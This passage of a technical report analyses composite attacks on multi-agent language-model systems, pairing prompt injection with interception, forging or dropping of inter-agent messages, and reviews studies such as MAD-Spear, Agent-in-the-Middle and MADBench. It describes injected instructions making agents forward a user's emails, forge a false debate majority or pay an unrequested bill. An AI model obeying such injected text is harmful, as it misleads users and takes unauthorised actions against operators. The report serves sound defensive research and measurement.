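# Composite attacks on multi-agent language-model systems: prompt injection combined with attacks on communication channels

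## Agents, messages and the two kinds of attack

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of software agents that each run on a large language model and exchange messages to complete a shared task. Developers use such systems to write software, analyse documents and answer hard questions, either by giving each agent part of the work or by having several agents debate the same problem. These systems are exposed to two kinds of attack, which a composite attack combines. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow the attacker instead of its operator or user. In a channel attack, the attacker interferes with how messages travel between agents.

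Surveys tend to classify prompt injection and attacks on communication channels separately. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025), for example, catalogues more than thirty attack techniques and lists prompt injection under input manipulation, separately from weaknesses in the protocols that agents use to communicate. But an attacker who can rewrite a message can put an instruction in it, and a planted instruction can make an agent withhold or rewrite the messages it handles. Testing whether the combined attack achieves more than the separate effects would suggest requires also running each attack alone.

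### One request through three agents

Suppose a user asks a travel service for a return flight from Berlin to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel, all for under 600 euros. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a travel system like this to illustrate normal operation. The request goes first to an orchestrator, the agent that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The orchestrator works with two specialists, a flight agent with access to airline databases and a hotel agent with access to booking sites.

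The orchestrator's model receives one text containing the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request. From this it generates one message with cities, dates and a price ceiling for the flight agent, and another with dates and a price ceiling for the hotel agent. The hotel agent's model then receives a text containing its own system prompt, the orchestrator's message and, once the agent has run a search, the listings. It generates a reply with a room at 330 euros for the three nights. The flight agent works the same way and replies with a fare of 210 euros. The software around the orchestrator appends both replies to its model's existing text, and the model generates an itinerary for 540 euros, perhaps followed by a call to a payment tool.

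A model's context is the text available to it when it generates its next output. By the end of this exchange, the orchestrator's context holds the developer's instructions, the user's wishes and two messages from elsewhere, one after another. Special markers usually separate these parts, but the markers are themselves part of the same sequence. The surrounding software records which connection delivered the hotel agent's reply, but the model receives only the words and their labels. The orchestrator also cannot inspect how the hotel agent produced its reply, since the remote agents in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* are black boxes that expose only a natural-language interface. A sentence that a hotel owner wrote for a listing may therefore reach the orchestrator through the hotel agent, quoted or paraphrased, and appear a few hundred words below the orchestrator's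 own instructions.

### Why prompt injection works

In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the user input field. In an indirect injection, the attacker places it in material that the agent processes, such as a web page, a file or a database record, and may have no access to the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a user's internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks an agent to summarize the inbox, the agent processes that email too and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to many inboxes.

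In the travel system, the equivalent is a hotel listing that contains an instruction for booking agents. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, add a separate category, inter-agent injection, for instructions that reach an agent in a message from another agent. They argue that it succeeds because agents cannot reliably distinguish injected instructions from legitimate messages when both "arrive through the same text channel".

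Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection because a database engine processes commands and values differently, and a programmer can specify in advance which is which. A language model performs a single operation on all the text so far, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Nothing in that operation limits which parts of the text can act as commands.

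David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever remove prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The term comes from an older class of flaw in which a privileged program uses its privileges on behalf of somebody who lacks them. Six months later, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel, of the software security organisation OWASP, had warned a conference that prompt injection remains an "unresolved problem".

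*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the fault to the embedding, the list of numbers into which a model converts each token before any other processing. In a conventional model, a given token has the same embedding whether it occurs in an instruction or in a document for translation, so the model must infer the token's role from context. An earlier study by Zverev and others measured how well models do this by placing an unrelated instruction sometimes in the instruction part of the input and sometimes in the data part. A model scores well if it executes the instruction in the first position and ignores it in the second. No model in that study did so reliably.

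ASIDE, the remedy, rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed angle, so that each embedding encodes whether its token is an instruction or data. On open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, this raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over a conventional design with the same training. Average injection success fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one benchmark and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another. The missing boundary between instructions and data thus explains a good part of the problem, and adding one helps but does not prevent every injection.

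Zverev and colleagues assume that the system can label data as data beforehand, as an email program can with the body of an email. Messages between agents are harder to label this way. The hotel agent has to treat the orchestrator's message as an instruction, or it would do no work. Anyone who can forge or alter that message can therefore put text where the hotel agent is designed to follow instructions.

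### What a channel attacker can do

The classic channel attacker is a man in the middle. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) adopts a definition in which this attacker covertly intercepts, modifies or relays communications between two parties who believe they are in direct contact. It also observes that exchanges between agents often lack rigorous authentication and integrity guarantees, so the recipient cannot reliably check who sent a message or whether it changed on the way. Such an attacker has six possible actions, which require quite different levels of access.

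| Action | In the travel system | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Learn the user's dates and budget | Traffic in readable form: an unencrypted link, a log, or a server that relays messages |
| Alter | Change the room price in the hotel agent's reply | A position on the path, readable messages, and no integrity check at the receiving end |
| Drop | Suppress the flight agent's reply | A position on the path; the content can stay encrypted |
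| Delay | Hold the reply until the orchestrator stops waiting | As for dropping, plus somewhere to store the message |
| Forge | Send the orchestrator a reply that the hotel agent never produced | A way to reach the recipient, and either no check on senders or a stolen key |
| Redirect | Send the hotel request to an agent of the attacker's own | Control over addressing: a directory of agents, a routing table, or the orchestrator's choice of recipient |

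How often an outsider can get access to messages between agents depends on where the agents run. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* acknowledges that some frameworks run all their agents on one machine and pass messages by function call or between local processes. These systems have no network traffic between agents to intercept, and an attacker who already controls the machine has simpler options. The risk is greater when agents run on different servers with different owners. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-in-the-Middle, an attack intended for this setting that rewrites messages on their way to one victim agent. The attacker has information about the task but not about the models or how the agents are connected, and can intercept and change only the messages the victim receives.

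Researchers have studied attacks on communication channels less than prompt injection. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers and found that 66 per cent concerned input-related weaknesses, including prompt injection. It describes message injection and impersonation as a new channel of attack introduced by multi-agent systems.

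Operators usually protect network links with transport encryption, most often TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic. TLS encrypts data between two endpoints, lets the receiving software detect alterations, and uses certificates to verify the server's identity and, if configured to do so, the client's. An attacker on the network path therefore can't read messages or alter them undetected, and forging them is hard. The attacker can still drop or delay messages by discarding or holding encrypted packets, and can often identify which packets to target from their addresses, sizes and timing.

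The connection also protects a message only in transit. The hotel agent's server decrypts the orchestrator's message on arrival, so anyone who controls that server can read it. The same is true of a message broker, a server that receives messages and passes them on, if each agent has an encrypted connection to the broker but not to the other agent. An attacker whose planted instruction controls what the hotel agent produces doesn't need to break any cryptography. The hotel agent's software encrypts the false reply and sends it over a valid connection, and the orchestrator's software correctly confirms that it came from the hotel agent. Message signing adds a cryptographic mark that shows which key signed a message and that nobody altered it afterwards. This lets the receiving agent check a message that came through a broker, but it doesn't expose the false reply, because the compromised agent's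 software signs with a valid key.

### Topology, false participants and conformity

How far a bad message spreads depends partly on topology, the pattern of who can send messages to whom. He et al. describe it by listing the agents that each agent receives from and sends to. In a chain, each agent receives from the one before and sends to the one after, so an attacker who controls an early link can influence every later agent. The travel system is a star with the orchestrator at its centre. In a tree, agents at the bottom pass summaries up to a parent. In a complete graph, every agent can send to every other. Five agents then have 20 one-way links, compared with four in a chain, and an agent whose messages are tampered with on one link still receives messages over the others.

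A Sybil identity is a false participant that an attacker creates so that one source counts as many. If a system lets any agent register and vote, an attacker who registers four extra agents gains four extra votes. The system can detect this only by checking who controls each identity, because counting messages doesn't reveal that they share a source.

A Byzantine agent is one that may behave in any way, including maliciously. It may stop responding, answer at random, or send different answers to different peers. Engineers of distributed systems introduced the idea so that their guarantees would not depend on assumptions about how a component fails. An agent controlled by a prompt injection counts as Byzantine, as does one with an ordinary bug.

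Conformity is a model's tendency to adopt the answer that most of its peers appear to hold. An agent can judge the majority only from the messages that reach it, so forged votes and lost messages can change the apparent majority even if no honest agent changes its own answer. An attack on multi-agent debate, in which agents revise their answers over several rounds after receiving each other's, exploits this.

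### Three ways to combine the attacks

In the simplest combination, the attacker delivers the injection through the channel, altering or forging a message so that it contains an instruction that the recipient's model follows. Agent-in-the-Middle is an example. The attacker needs channel access from the start, but has the advantage that the injected text appears to come from a fellow agent instead of a stranger's web page.

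An attacker with no network access can also start with prompt injection and use it to attack the channel. An instruction in a hotel listing makes the hotel agent leave out some of its findings, send work to the wrong place, or copy the instruction into its next message. The agent then acts as a hostile relay, carrying out channel actions for the attacker. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, holds that in a well-isolated system an agent's message stays "a bounded contribution rather than an unverified control signal". It argues that failure begins when the system trusts messages between agents by default. Its leading example is *Prompt Infection*, a 2024 study by Lee and Tiwari, in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others.

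The attacker can also run the two attacks side by side, against different parts of the system. For example, an injection makes the hotel agent recommend an overpriced room while the attacker drops every network message from a second agent that compares prices. Neither attack causes the other, but the attacker hopes each will strengthen the other by removing an obstacle. This may not happen in a given system.

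### Measuring a combination

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. It is very sensitive to how the experimenter counts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides successful attacks by total attempts. In its public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent across models.

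Anthropic reports that attacks from such competitions succeed against Claude Fable 5.1 with a probability of 0.1 per cent in one attempt and 1.0 per cent within 15. An automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios, on which it had also trained. Against the model without its dedicated injection detectors, it succeeded in 9.26 per cent of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. All of these figures describe injection against single agents.

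Attacks also differ in their goals. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) uses "attack success rate" for two measures: the share of queries that a system refuses, for one attack, and the share of tasks it gets wrong, for others. The second measure includes errors that the system would have made without an attack.

To find out whether two attacks strengthen each other, an experimenter has to run the same tasks under four conditions: no attack, the injection only, the channel attack only, and both. If p stands for the attack success rate in each condition, then

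interaction effect = p(both) − p(injection only) − p(channel only) + p(neither).

In an invented example, the attacker's goal comes about in 0 per cent of runs with no attack, 20 per cent with the injection only, 10 per cent with the channel attack only and 60 per cent with both. The interaction effect is 60 − 20 − 10 + 0 = 30 percentage points. Comparing the combined attack with the injection alone would give 40 points, but that includes the 10 points the channel attack achieves on its own. The last term, the rate with no attack, corrects for background failures. If the system in this example got 10 per cent of tasks wrong with no attack, and this raised every rate by 10 points, the rates would be 10, 30, 20 and 70 per cent. Subtracting both single-attack rates would then remove the background 10 twice, and adding it back once would give 30 again.

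This report uses the interaction effect to judge whether a paper has shown that two attacks work better together than their separate results would predict. A paper that reports a high success rate for the combination but omits the single attacks has shown only that the combination works. It may still argue convincingly that the combination works better than the single attacks would predict, but it has not measured this.

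If two attacks succeed independently in 20 and 10 per cent of runs, combining them would succeed in 28 per cent, because both sometimes succeed in the same run. Their interaction effect would be minus 2 points. When one attack already works nearly always, the combination has little room to improve on it. If the injection succeeds in 95 per cent of runs and the channel attack in 10, the interaction effect is minus 5 points even if the combination never fails. Small experiments also give noisy estimates, since the effect is calculated from four uncertain rates. With 50 runs in each condition, the invented 30-point effect would have a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly 19 points either way, and with 500 runs about 6.

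When one attack delivers the other, testing each "alone" also requires a careful definition. An instruction that never reaches the victim has a success rate of zero, so it is a weak baseline. In a fairer test of channel delivery, the injection-only condition would place the same instruction in a web page or document, and the channel-only condition would have the channel attacker insert false statements that contain no instructions. For a hostile relay, the channel-only condition could be a network attacker who drops or redirects the same messages while every agent behaves normally.

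## Forged votes and lost messages in a multi-agent debate

Many systems for multi-agent debate build on SoM, a framework by Yilun Du and others. In each round, its software copies the other agents' latest answers into each model's context, each with a short fixed label in front, and prompts the model for an updated answer. After the last round, the system adopts the answer that most agents gave. Part of the benefit comes from conformity, which can lead an agent that made a mistake to adopt the answer its peers agree on, but can also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer.

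In *MAD-SPEAR* (July 2025), Cui and Du describe an attack in which one compromised agent produces what looks like a majority. They also propose combining it with a channel attack that removes honest messages. They give a formula for this composite attack but report no experiment on it.

### How one message becomes several votes

The attacker needs no access to the debate software, because agents may consult outside material such as web pages, CVs or social media posts, and the attacker plants an instruction there. The agent that processes the instruction then ignores its peers. It writes a detailed solution with a wrong result, leaving out the steps where a reader would notice the error. It repeats the solution twice in the same message, each time under the label that SoM uses to introduce another agent. The message ends with a claim that a hundred highly regarded agents reached the same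 answer with complete confidence.

An honest agent's model receives all this in one long text, where the three labelled solutions look like the work of three peers. Cui and Du call the two invented peers Sybil agents. Unlike ordinary Sybil identities, these never register with the system and exist only as text in a legitimate member's message, so Cui and Du conclude that conventional Sybil defences are largely ineffective against them. They suggest searching the debate's logs for the compromised agent and ignoring its later output, but do not test this.

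A worked solution can make a wrong answer more persuasive than the bare answer would be. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models one peer who supported a wrong answer, and varied how the peer argued for it. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, adopted the wrong answer in 64.4 per cent of cases when the peer only stated it, and in 87.0 per cent when the peer gave plausible false reasoning specific to the question. The same change raised adoption from 20.0 to 37.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4 to 54.4 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so these rates are higher than an ordinary debate would produce. The difference between the two conditions is more informative, although length may explain part of it, because the false reasoning was longer than the bare answer.

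*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that an agent's accuracy declines when it faces a larger adversarial group, more capable peers or longer arguments. MAD-Spear imitates all three in one message and requires compromising only one agent.

### The tolerance margin

Cui and Du measure a debate's safety by the number of agents with a correct answer minus the number with a wrong answer or abnormal behaviour. They call this the tolerance factor, e; the term here is tolerance margin. If m agents are right and w are wrong before the debate begins, then

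e = m − w.

Forging L extra peers adds L wrong answers:

e = m − (w + L).

If a channel attacker also makes C correct messages disappear, the margin falls again:

e = (m − C) − (w + L) = m − w − L − C.

Cui and Du state that e becomes negative after the injection and falls far below zero when the injection is combined with message loss. They say message loss alone usually does little harm, because a debate can tolerate some missing replies and the lost ones may be right or wrong. When an injected agent is also present, they write, the forged solutions "precisely compensate for the missing messages". They cite Agent-in-the-Middle as their example of a channel attack, but that attack rewrites messages, and their formula models only their removal.

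Combining forged votes with lost messages can help an attacker in two ways. It shifts the majority, because forged votes add to the count for the false answer and lost messages reduce the count for the correct one. It can also conceal the attack. An agent in a group of four should receive three replies. If both correct replies are lost and the compromised one contains three solutions, the agent's model still receives three peer solutions, all false. This concealment works only if the attacker adds as many forged solutions as it removes messages, and only if the recipient counts solutions. Software that counts incoming messages would find one instead of three.

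The formula subtracts L and C separately, so their effects on the margin add up, which doesn't show that the attacks reinforce each other. The success rate would rise by more than the sum of the attacks' separate effects only if agents responded nonlinearly to the margin, for instance by keeping their answers while the margin is positive and changing them once it turns negative.

### Four agents, one of them compromised

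Cui and Du do not calculate the margin for their main setup, which has four agents, one of them compromised, and L = 2. If the three honest agents all start with the correct answer, the margin is 3 − 1 = 2 without forged peers and 3 − 3 = 0 with them. That is a tie, although the paper says the margin turns negative. There are two ways to get a negative margin. One is to count only the honest agent's peers, which gives 2 − 3 = −1, but the paper defines the margin over the whole group. The other is to count the hundred supporting agents claimed in the message, which gives −100.

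The table shows the answers available to one honest agent, including its own, when messages to it go missing.

| What happens to the three incoming messages | Every labelled solution counts | One vote per verified sender |
|---|---|---|
| All arrive | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| One correct message is lost | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Both correct messages are lost | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| The compromised agent's message is lost | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 |

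If the network loses one of the three messages at random, the margin in the middle column is −1 with probability 2/3 and +3 with probability 1/3. The +3 occurs when the lost message is the one carrying all the false votes. Random loss therefore produces a false majority in most cases, even though the average margin of +1/3 is slightly better for the honest agent than the tie when every message arrives. An attacker who controls the injected agent would choose which message to drop, since the attacker knows which sender to spare and can identify the others by their packet addresses.

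Under these conditions, it is easy to argue for a strong interaction. For example, an agent that always adopts the visible majority answer and keeps its own in a tie would stay correct with no attack, with one lost message alone, and with the injection alone. It would switch only when the attacker forges two peers and removes a correct message. The attack's success rates are then 0, 0, 0 and 100 per cent, and the interaction effect is 100 percentage points, or 67 if the loss is random.

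Real models respond less sharply, but still unevenly. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o four constructed peer answers and varied how many were correct. The model was right in 89.2 per cent of cases with three correct peers, 61.2 per cent with two, 14.0 per cent with one and 5.6 per cent with none. Going from three correct peers to two lowers accuracy by 28.0 points, and going from two to one lowers it by another 47.2, so the two changes together do more than twice the damage of the first. If the debate starts with only two correct peers, the first change lowers accuracy by 47.2 points and the second by just 8.4. The same pair of attacks might therefore reinforce each other on an easy question, where most agents begin with the right answer, and partly duplicate each other's effect on a hard one. The experiment replaced each correct answer with a wrong one, which shifts the vote more than a missing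 message does.

The right-hand column of the table shows the results if code counts the votes and accepts only one from each verified sender. Message signing would make this possible by showing that all three solutions came from one key. The worst case for the honest agent is then a tie, even if it receives nothing from its honest peers. A separate vote counter is less protected because it has no answer of its own. An attacker who can remove all three correct messages leaves it with only the false one.

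Counting votes correctly doesn't stop forged votes from persuading agents. SoM takes its final vote over the agents' last answers, so with three honest agents out of four, a wrong answer wins outright only if at least two honest agents end up wrong. If all three began with the right answer, the forged votes must have changed those agents' minds before the final count. Counting one vote per sender therefore guarantees the tie only for answers that agents fix before they receive the forged text. The software could instead reduce every message to a single answer before passing it on, but the agents would then lose the reasoning that a debate is supposed to let them exchange.

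Classical protocols for tolerating Byzantine faults offer less protection in a multi-agent debate than among conventional machines. They can keep N machines in agreement when f of them are Byzantine, as long as N is at least 3f + 1, and one compromised agent in four meets that condition. But they assume that the remaining machines follow a fixed procedure whatever the faulty ones send. An honest language model has no such procedure and may change its answer because a message was convincing.

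### What Cui and Du measured

For the main experiments, Cui and Du modified SoM to combine different models. The attacked agent, always the first of the four, ran on DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model that reasons at length before answering. The others appear to have run on moonshot-v1-32k, a conventional model. All four agents debated for three rounds. They answered school-level arithmetic problems from GSM-Ranges, which makes such problems harder by enlarging the numbers, and questions on logical fallacies from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

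| Questions | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under MAD-Spear |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, level 3 | 100% | 60% |
| Arithmetic, level 4 | 100% | 26.67% |
| Logical fallacies | 86.67% | 46.67% |

The level 3 figure under attack is derived from the average over levels 3 and 4, for which Cui and Du give an attack success rate of 56.66 per cent, counting any wrong final answer as a success. Agents generated about 85,100 output tokens on average with the attack, compared with 26,900 without it. The three copies of the false solution explain some of the increase, but the honest agents also wrote more. Cui and Du examined the reasoning of agents on reasoning models and found that they repeatedly returned to the conflict between their own answer and the apparent majority. In the end, these agents tended to trust their first answer more than agents on conventional models did.

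All the percentages in the table are multiples of one fifteenth (26.67 per cent, for example, is 4 correct answers out of 15), so each set probably had 15 questions or a small multiple of 15. Even with 15 questions, a fall from 15 correct answers to 4 is far too large to be chance. The fall from 13 to 7 on logical fallacies is borderline, with a p-value of about 0.05 in a two-sided Fisher test that treats the two sets of runs as independent.

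The comparison attack had a success rate of 6.67 per cent. Cui and Du took it from an earlier study in which an injected instruction traps an agent in a loop by telling it to repeat its last action. In the debate it added 12 tokens to an average of 26,947, so it hardly affected the agents. Beating it doesn't show that the forged peers caused MAD-Spear's success. The paper lacks the run needed to show this, in which the compromised agent presents the same false solution once, under its own label and without the hundred supporters.

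On the level 3 questions, Cui and Du enlarged the group to six agents with one compromised, and the attack remained about as effective. If they kept to their rule that L is half the number of agents, the margin was 5 − 4 = 1. With L = 2, it would have been 2. Honest votes outnumbered forged ones in either case, yet the debate still failed. Cui and Du attribute this to the end of the message, which urges other agents to believe the false solutions. That is plausible, but it means their margin does not predict when the attack works. It also weakens the case for combining forged votes with lost messages, because one missing message hardly matters if models accept a claim of a hundred supporters.

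The other test replaced the mixed group with copies of a single model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat. Accuracy on a subset of the logical fallacies questions fell from 94 to 78 per cent, a drop of 16 points, compared with 40 in the mixed group.

### The composite attack that nobody ran

All of these experiments test the injection while every message arrives. Cui and Du never run the composite attack. Readers could miss this because Cui and Du introduce the injection and the composite together in their conclusion, then write that "these attacks significantly impair MAD performance". There appears to be no later version of the paper and no independent replication.

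Calculating an interaction effect requires rates for four conditions, and the paper gives only those for no attack and for injection alone. In *Free-MAD*, a later paper with the same first author, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested message loss on SoM. They found that accuracy fell by up to 20 per cent when half the agents received nothing from their peers, although they note that lost messages can also keep wrong answers out. They used other models and mostly other questions, so their result can't serve as the missing rate for message loss alone, and nobody has reported the rate for both attacks together.

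The experiment would be easy to set up, because the software only has to omit one reply when it assembles an honest agent's context. Cui and Du already describe a suitable setup in Sparse MAD, a form of debate that uses less computation and in which each agent receives only some of its peers' answers. They call this "exactly equivalent" to a debate under a channel attack and infer that MAD-Spear would work there too. Testing MAD-Spear on Sparse MAD would have given a first measurement of the combined attack. The equivalence isn't quite exact, because an attacker can choose to remove correct messages, while a sparse design omits messages regardless of whether they are correct.

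Their most dramatic result also leaves little room for a combined attack to do more damage. At level 4, the injection alone raises the rate of wrong answers from 0 to 73.33 per cent. Even if the combined attack made every answer wrong, the interaction effect would be 26.67 points minus the effect of message loss alone. With 15 questions per condition, the 95 per cent margin of error would be more than 20 points either way. A useful test would need many more questions and a weaker injection, perhaps one without the hundred supporters.

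### Losing the strongest agent

Some of MAD-Spear's effect may come from depriving the group of the attacked agent's help rather than from forged votes. That agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model in the group. Cui and Du report that, without an attack, the mixed group answered 93.33 per cent of the arithmetic questions correctly, while four Moonshot agents without DeepSeek-R1 answered only about 60 per cent correctly. They present this as a benefit of diversity, but it also suggests that the mixed group would have lost many points if DeepSeek-R1 had merely dropped out.

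In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) use the term replacement cost for the drop in the honest agents' accuracy when a hostile peer replaces a helpful one. They ran debates among three agents on hard mathematics problems. With three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, 42 per cent of the honest agents' final answers were correct. When the stronger gpt-oss-120b took one seat and behaved honestly, the figure rose to 71 per cent. When they instructed gpt-oss-120b to argue for a wrong answer, the figure was 22 per cent. The replacement cost was therefore 49 points. Compared with the all-Llama group, 29 of those points are lost help and 20 are harm that the hostile agent added.

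The same split could explain why MAD-Spear lowered the uniform Qwen group's score on logical fallacies by only 16 points. No member of that group was stronger than the others, so the attacker had no exceptional member to remove. The models and the number of questions also differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation. A cleaner experiment would add a condition in which DeepSeek-R1 sends nothing.

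Studies of conformity need to control for agents that change their answers without peer influence. Hao and colleagues asked five GPT-4o agents to reconsider their answers to questions on which they had disagreed. In 37 per cent of cases, an agent changed its answer without receiving anything from its peers. Among the cases where the answer stayed the same, agents adopted a peer's answer 29.3 per cent of the time after learning what the others had chosen. A study that counted every change during a debate as conformity would greatly overstate it. This objection applies less to MAD-Spear, since accuracy at levels 3 and 4 stayed at 100 per cent over the same number of rounds without an attack. Still, the comparison can't distinguish agents that followed the apparent majority from agents that lost track of a long and contradictory text.

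### MADBench and the limits of persuasion

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of attacks on debate. Five agents propose answers and debate for one round, then an orchestrator reads their final responses and decides. The agents can read files and retrieve documents, but only the orchestrator can change anything, for example by sending money. The benchmark has 356 tasks and 3,958 test cases, and most of the results are for GPT-4o.

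To find out whether debate helps, Liu and colleagues give the same attack to a single agent and calculate an amplification factor:

amplification factor = effect of the attack on the debate ÷ effect of the attack on a single agent.

A factor below 1 means the debate weakens the attack, and a factor above 1 means the debate amplifies it. The effect can be the rate of wrong answers, the rate of unauthorised actions or the number of extra tokens used. For wrong answers, the benchmark includes only tasks that the system solves without an attack.

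| Attack family | What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The task text sent to every agent | Harmful answers: factor 0.88 |
| Indirect prompt injection | A shared file, email or similar resource | Wrong results: 1.05; unauthorised actions when the attacker asks for a read: 1.93 |
| Poisoned retrieval | Documents available to three of the five agents | Wrong answers: 0.74 |
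| Tool hijacking | The description of a tool | Wrong answers: 0.87 |
| Coordinated malicious agents | The standing instructions of one to three agents | Up to 28.30% wrong answers; no factor |
| Compromised orchestrator | The orchestrator's standing instructions | 100% wrong answers; no factor |

Debate thus defeated most attempts to make the system give a wrong answer to a factual question. In one example, the attacker planted documents naming John Clarke as the American experimental physicist who won the 2022 Nobel Prize. Three agents retrieved them and answered Clarke, while the other two had clean documents and correctly answered John Clauser. No agent changed its answer during the debate, and the orchestrator chose Clauser because it judged the evidence for him to be better. A single agent working alone with the poisoned documents answered Clarke.

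Tasks that involve actions had the opposite result. In a banking task, the user asked the system to update an address according to a file. The attacker had added to the file an instruction to read an unrelated bill, which contained payment details. A single agent read the bill but then only updated the address. In the debate, two of the five agents initially recommended paying the bill. After one round, the agents had persuaded each other and all five recommended paying it, including one that had called the bill unrelated. The orchestrator then paid 98.70, although the attacker had asked only for the bill to be read.

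The rates for unauthorised actions need some caution, however. A question-answering task permits no changes, so the benchmark records a violation when the orchestrator saves its analysis in a new file. Liu and colleagues found this in two of the three attacked runs they examined for one question. Unlike the measure for wrong answers, the measure for unauthorised actions also counts tasks on which the system would have committed violations without an attack. Some of the largest amplification factors are infinite because a single agent committed no violations, and part of that difference may come from the orchestrator's tendency to save notes.

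The tests with coordinated malicious agents most closely resemble MAD-Spear. When three of the five agents argued for the same wrong answer, the system got 28.30 per cent of previously correct tasks wrong, which is consistent with 15 of 53 tasks. When the three each chose their own wrong answers, the rate was 11.32 per cent, or about 6 tasks. With one malicious agent in the colluding setup, the rate was 14.81 per cent.

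Yet among honest agents who began with the correct answer, no more than 3.26 per cent switched to a wrong one in any of these tests. Most of the damage must have arisen when the orchestrator made its decision. In a question about the highest-grossing film, the two honest agents began with *Avatar* and ended up unsure, but never endorsed the colluders' choice, *Avengers: Endgame*. The orchestrator then returned that film and cited the agreement of the other three agents. Overall, the language model acting as orchestrator resisted the colluders in more than 70 per cent of cases. A program counting one vote per sender would have done worse, because counting senders protects a debate only if most of them are honest, and the colluders would have won every such vote by three to two.

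Against three colluders, the rate of wrong answers fell further with newer models, to 6.90 per cent with GPT-5 and 3.28 per cent (about 2 of 61 tasks) with GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published a comparable result for MAD-Spear's forged peers on recent models.

Few honest agents gave way in MADBench, whereas the debates in MAD-Spear collapsed. This may be partly because the models and tasks differed and the colluders in MADBench did not pad their messages with extra voters. Honest agents' access to evidence may matter too. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), one malicious agent spread misinformation about news articles among GPT-4.1 agents, each of which had only part of the true article. The misinformation appeared in 58.9 per cent of final outputs, and 37.4 per cent of the normal agents repeated it in their own conclusions. GPT-4.1 had identified all of it as false when given the full article.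 Agents in MADBench could run their own searches during the debate, and in the film example an honest agent did so before rejecting a false claim. If access to evidence explains the difference, removing messages could be most harmful in debates where each agent depends on others for facts. The tolerance margin doesn't account for this because it counts every lost message as one vote.

MADBench does not test that possibility. Each of its attacks changes only one part of the system, and none drops messages between agents. Its amplification factor compares the same attack on two systems, so it cannot measure the interaction effect of two attacks on one system. One of its three strategies for malicious agents is to send different answers to different peers, which a channel attacker might also achieve by altering messages in transit. This strategy produced the fewest wrong answers of the three,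 5.66 per cent with three malicious agents, apparently because it split support among several wrong answers.

The compromised orchestrator comes closer to a composite attack. In the version aimed at accuracy, an added instruction makes it disregard the agents' final responses and return a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The prompt injection thus suppresses messages, and the attack succeeds every time. But the orchestrator also writes the final answer, so it could return the wrong one even if it took every response into account. Measuring how much the suppression contributes would require a run in which the same responses go missing but the orchestrator is uncompromised.

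Other recent work on debate also leaves the channels intact. *MiniRep* (2026), a defence that weights agents by their past performance, assumes that malicious agents always answer on time and that every agent receives the same proposals. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) places one malicious insider among three honest agents, the same proportion as in MAD-Spear, and lets all agents communicate with each other in its consensus game.

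## Intercepting a message and rewriting it as an instruction

Cui and Du argued for their composite attack on debate but never ran it, whereas He and colleagues ran theirs, Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker replaces messages on their way to one victim agent with an instruction and leaves the rest of the system alone.

A language model outside the system writes the instructions. It receives the intercepted messages, the attacker's goal and its previous instruction. At each exchange, it assesses how far that instruction moved the system towards the goal, then writes a new one. The instruction also has to suit the victim's role. In a software team, an agent that only analyses requirements can't add malicious code to the product, so the attacker would need it to pass on a requirement that a later agent turns into code.

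In the travel system, the attacker might rewrite the orchestrator's request to the hotel agent to include an instruction to recommend a particular hotel. The hotel agent then makes the recommendation itself, and the orchestrator receives it as an ordinary reply over a link that the attacker has not tampered with. The attack is composite because an attacker who can alter only the messages going to the hotel agent needs the injection to change its reply.

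### Four topologies and two goals

He and colleagues tested the attack on two multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, in which developers define agents that converse, and Camel, in which agents take the roles of user and assistant. Every agent, including the attacker's, ran on GPT-4o, so the results are for a 2024 model. The tasks were biology and physics questions from MMLU and short programming problems from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks.

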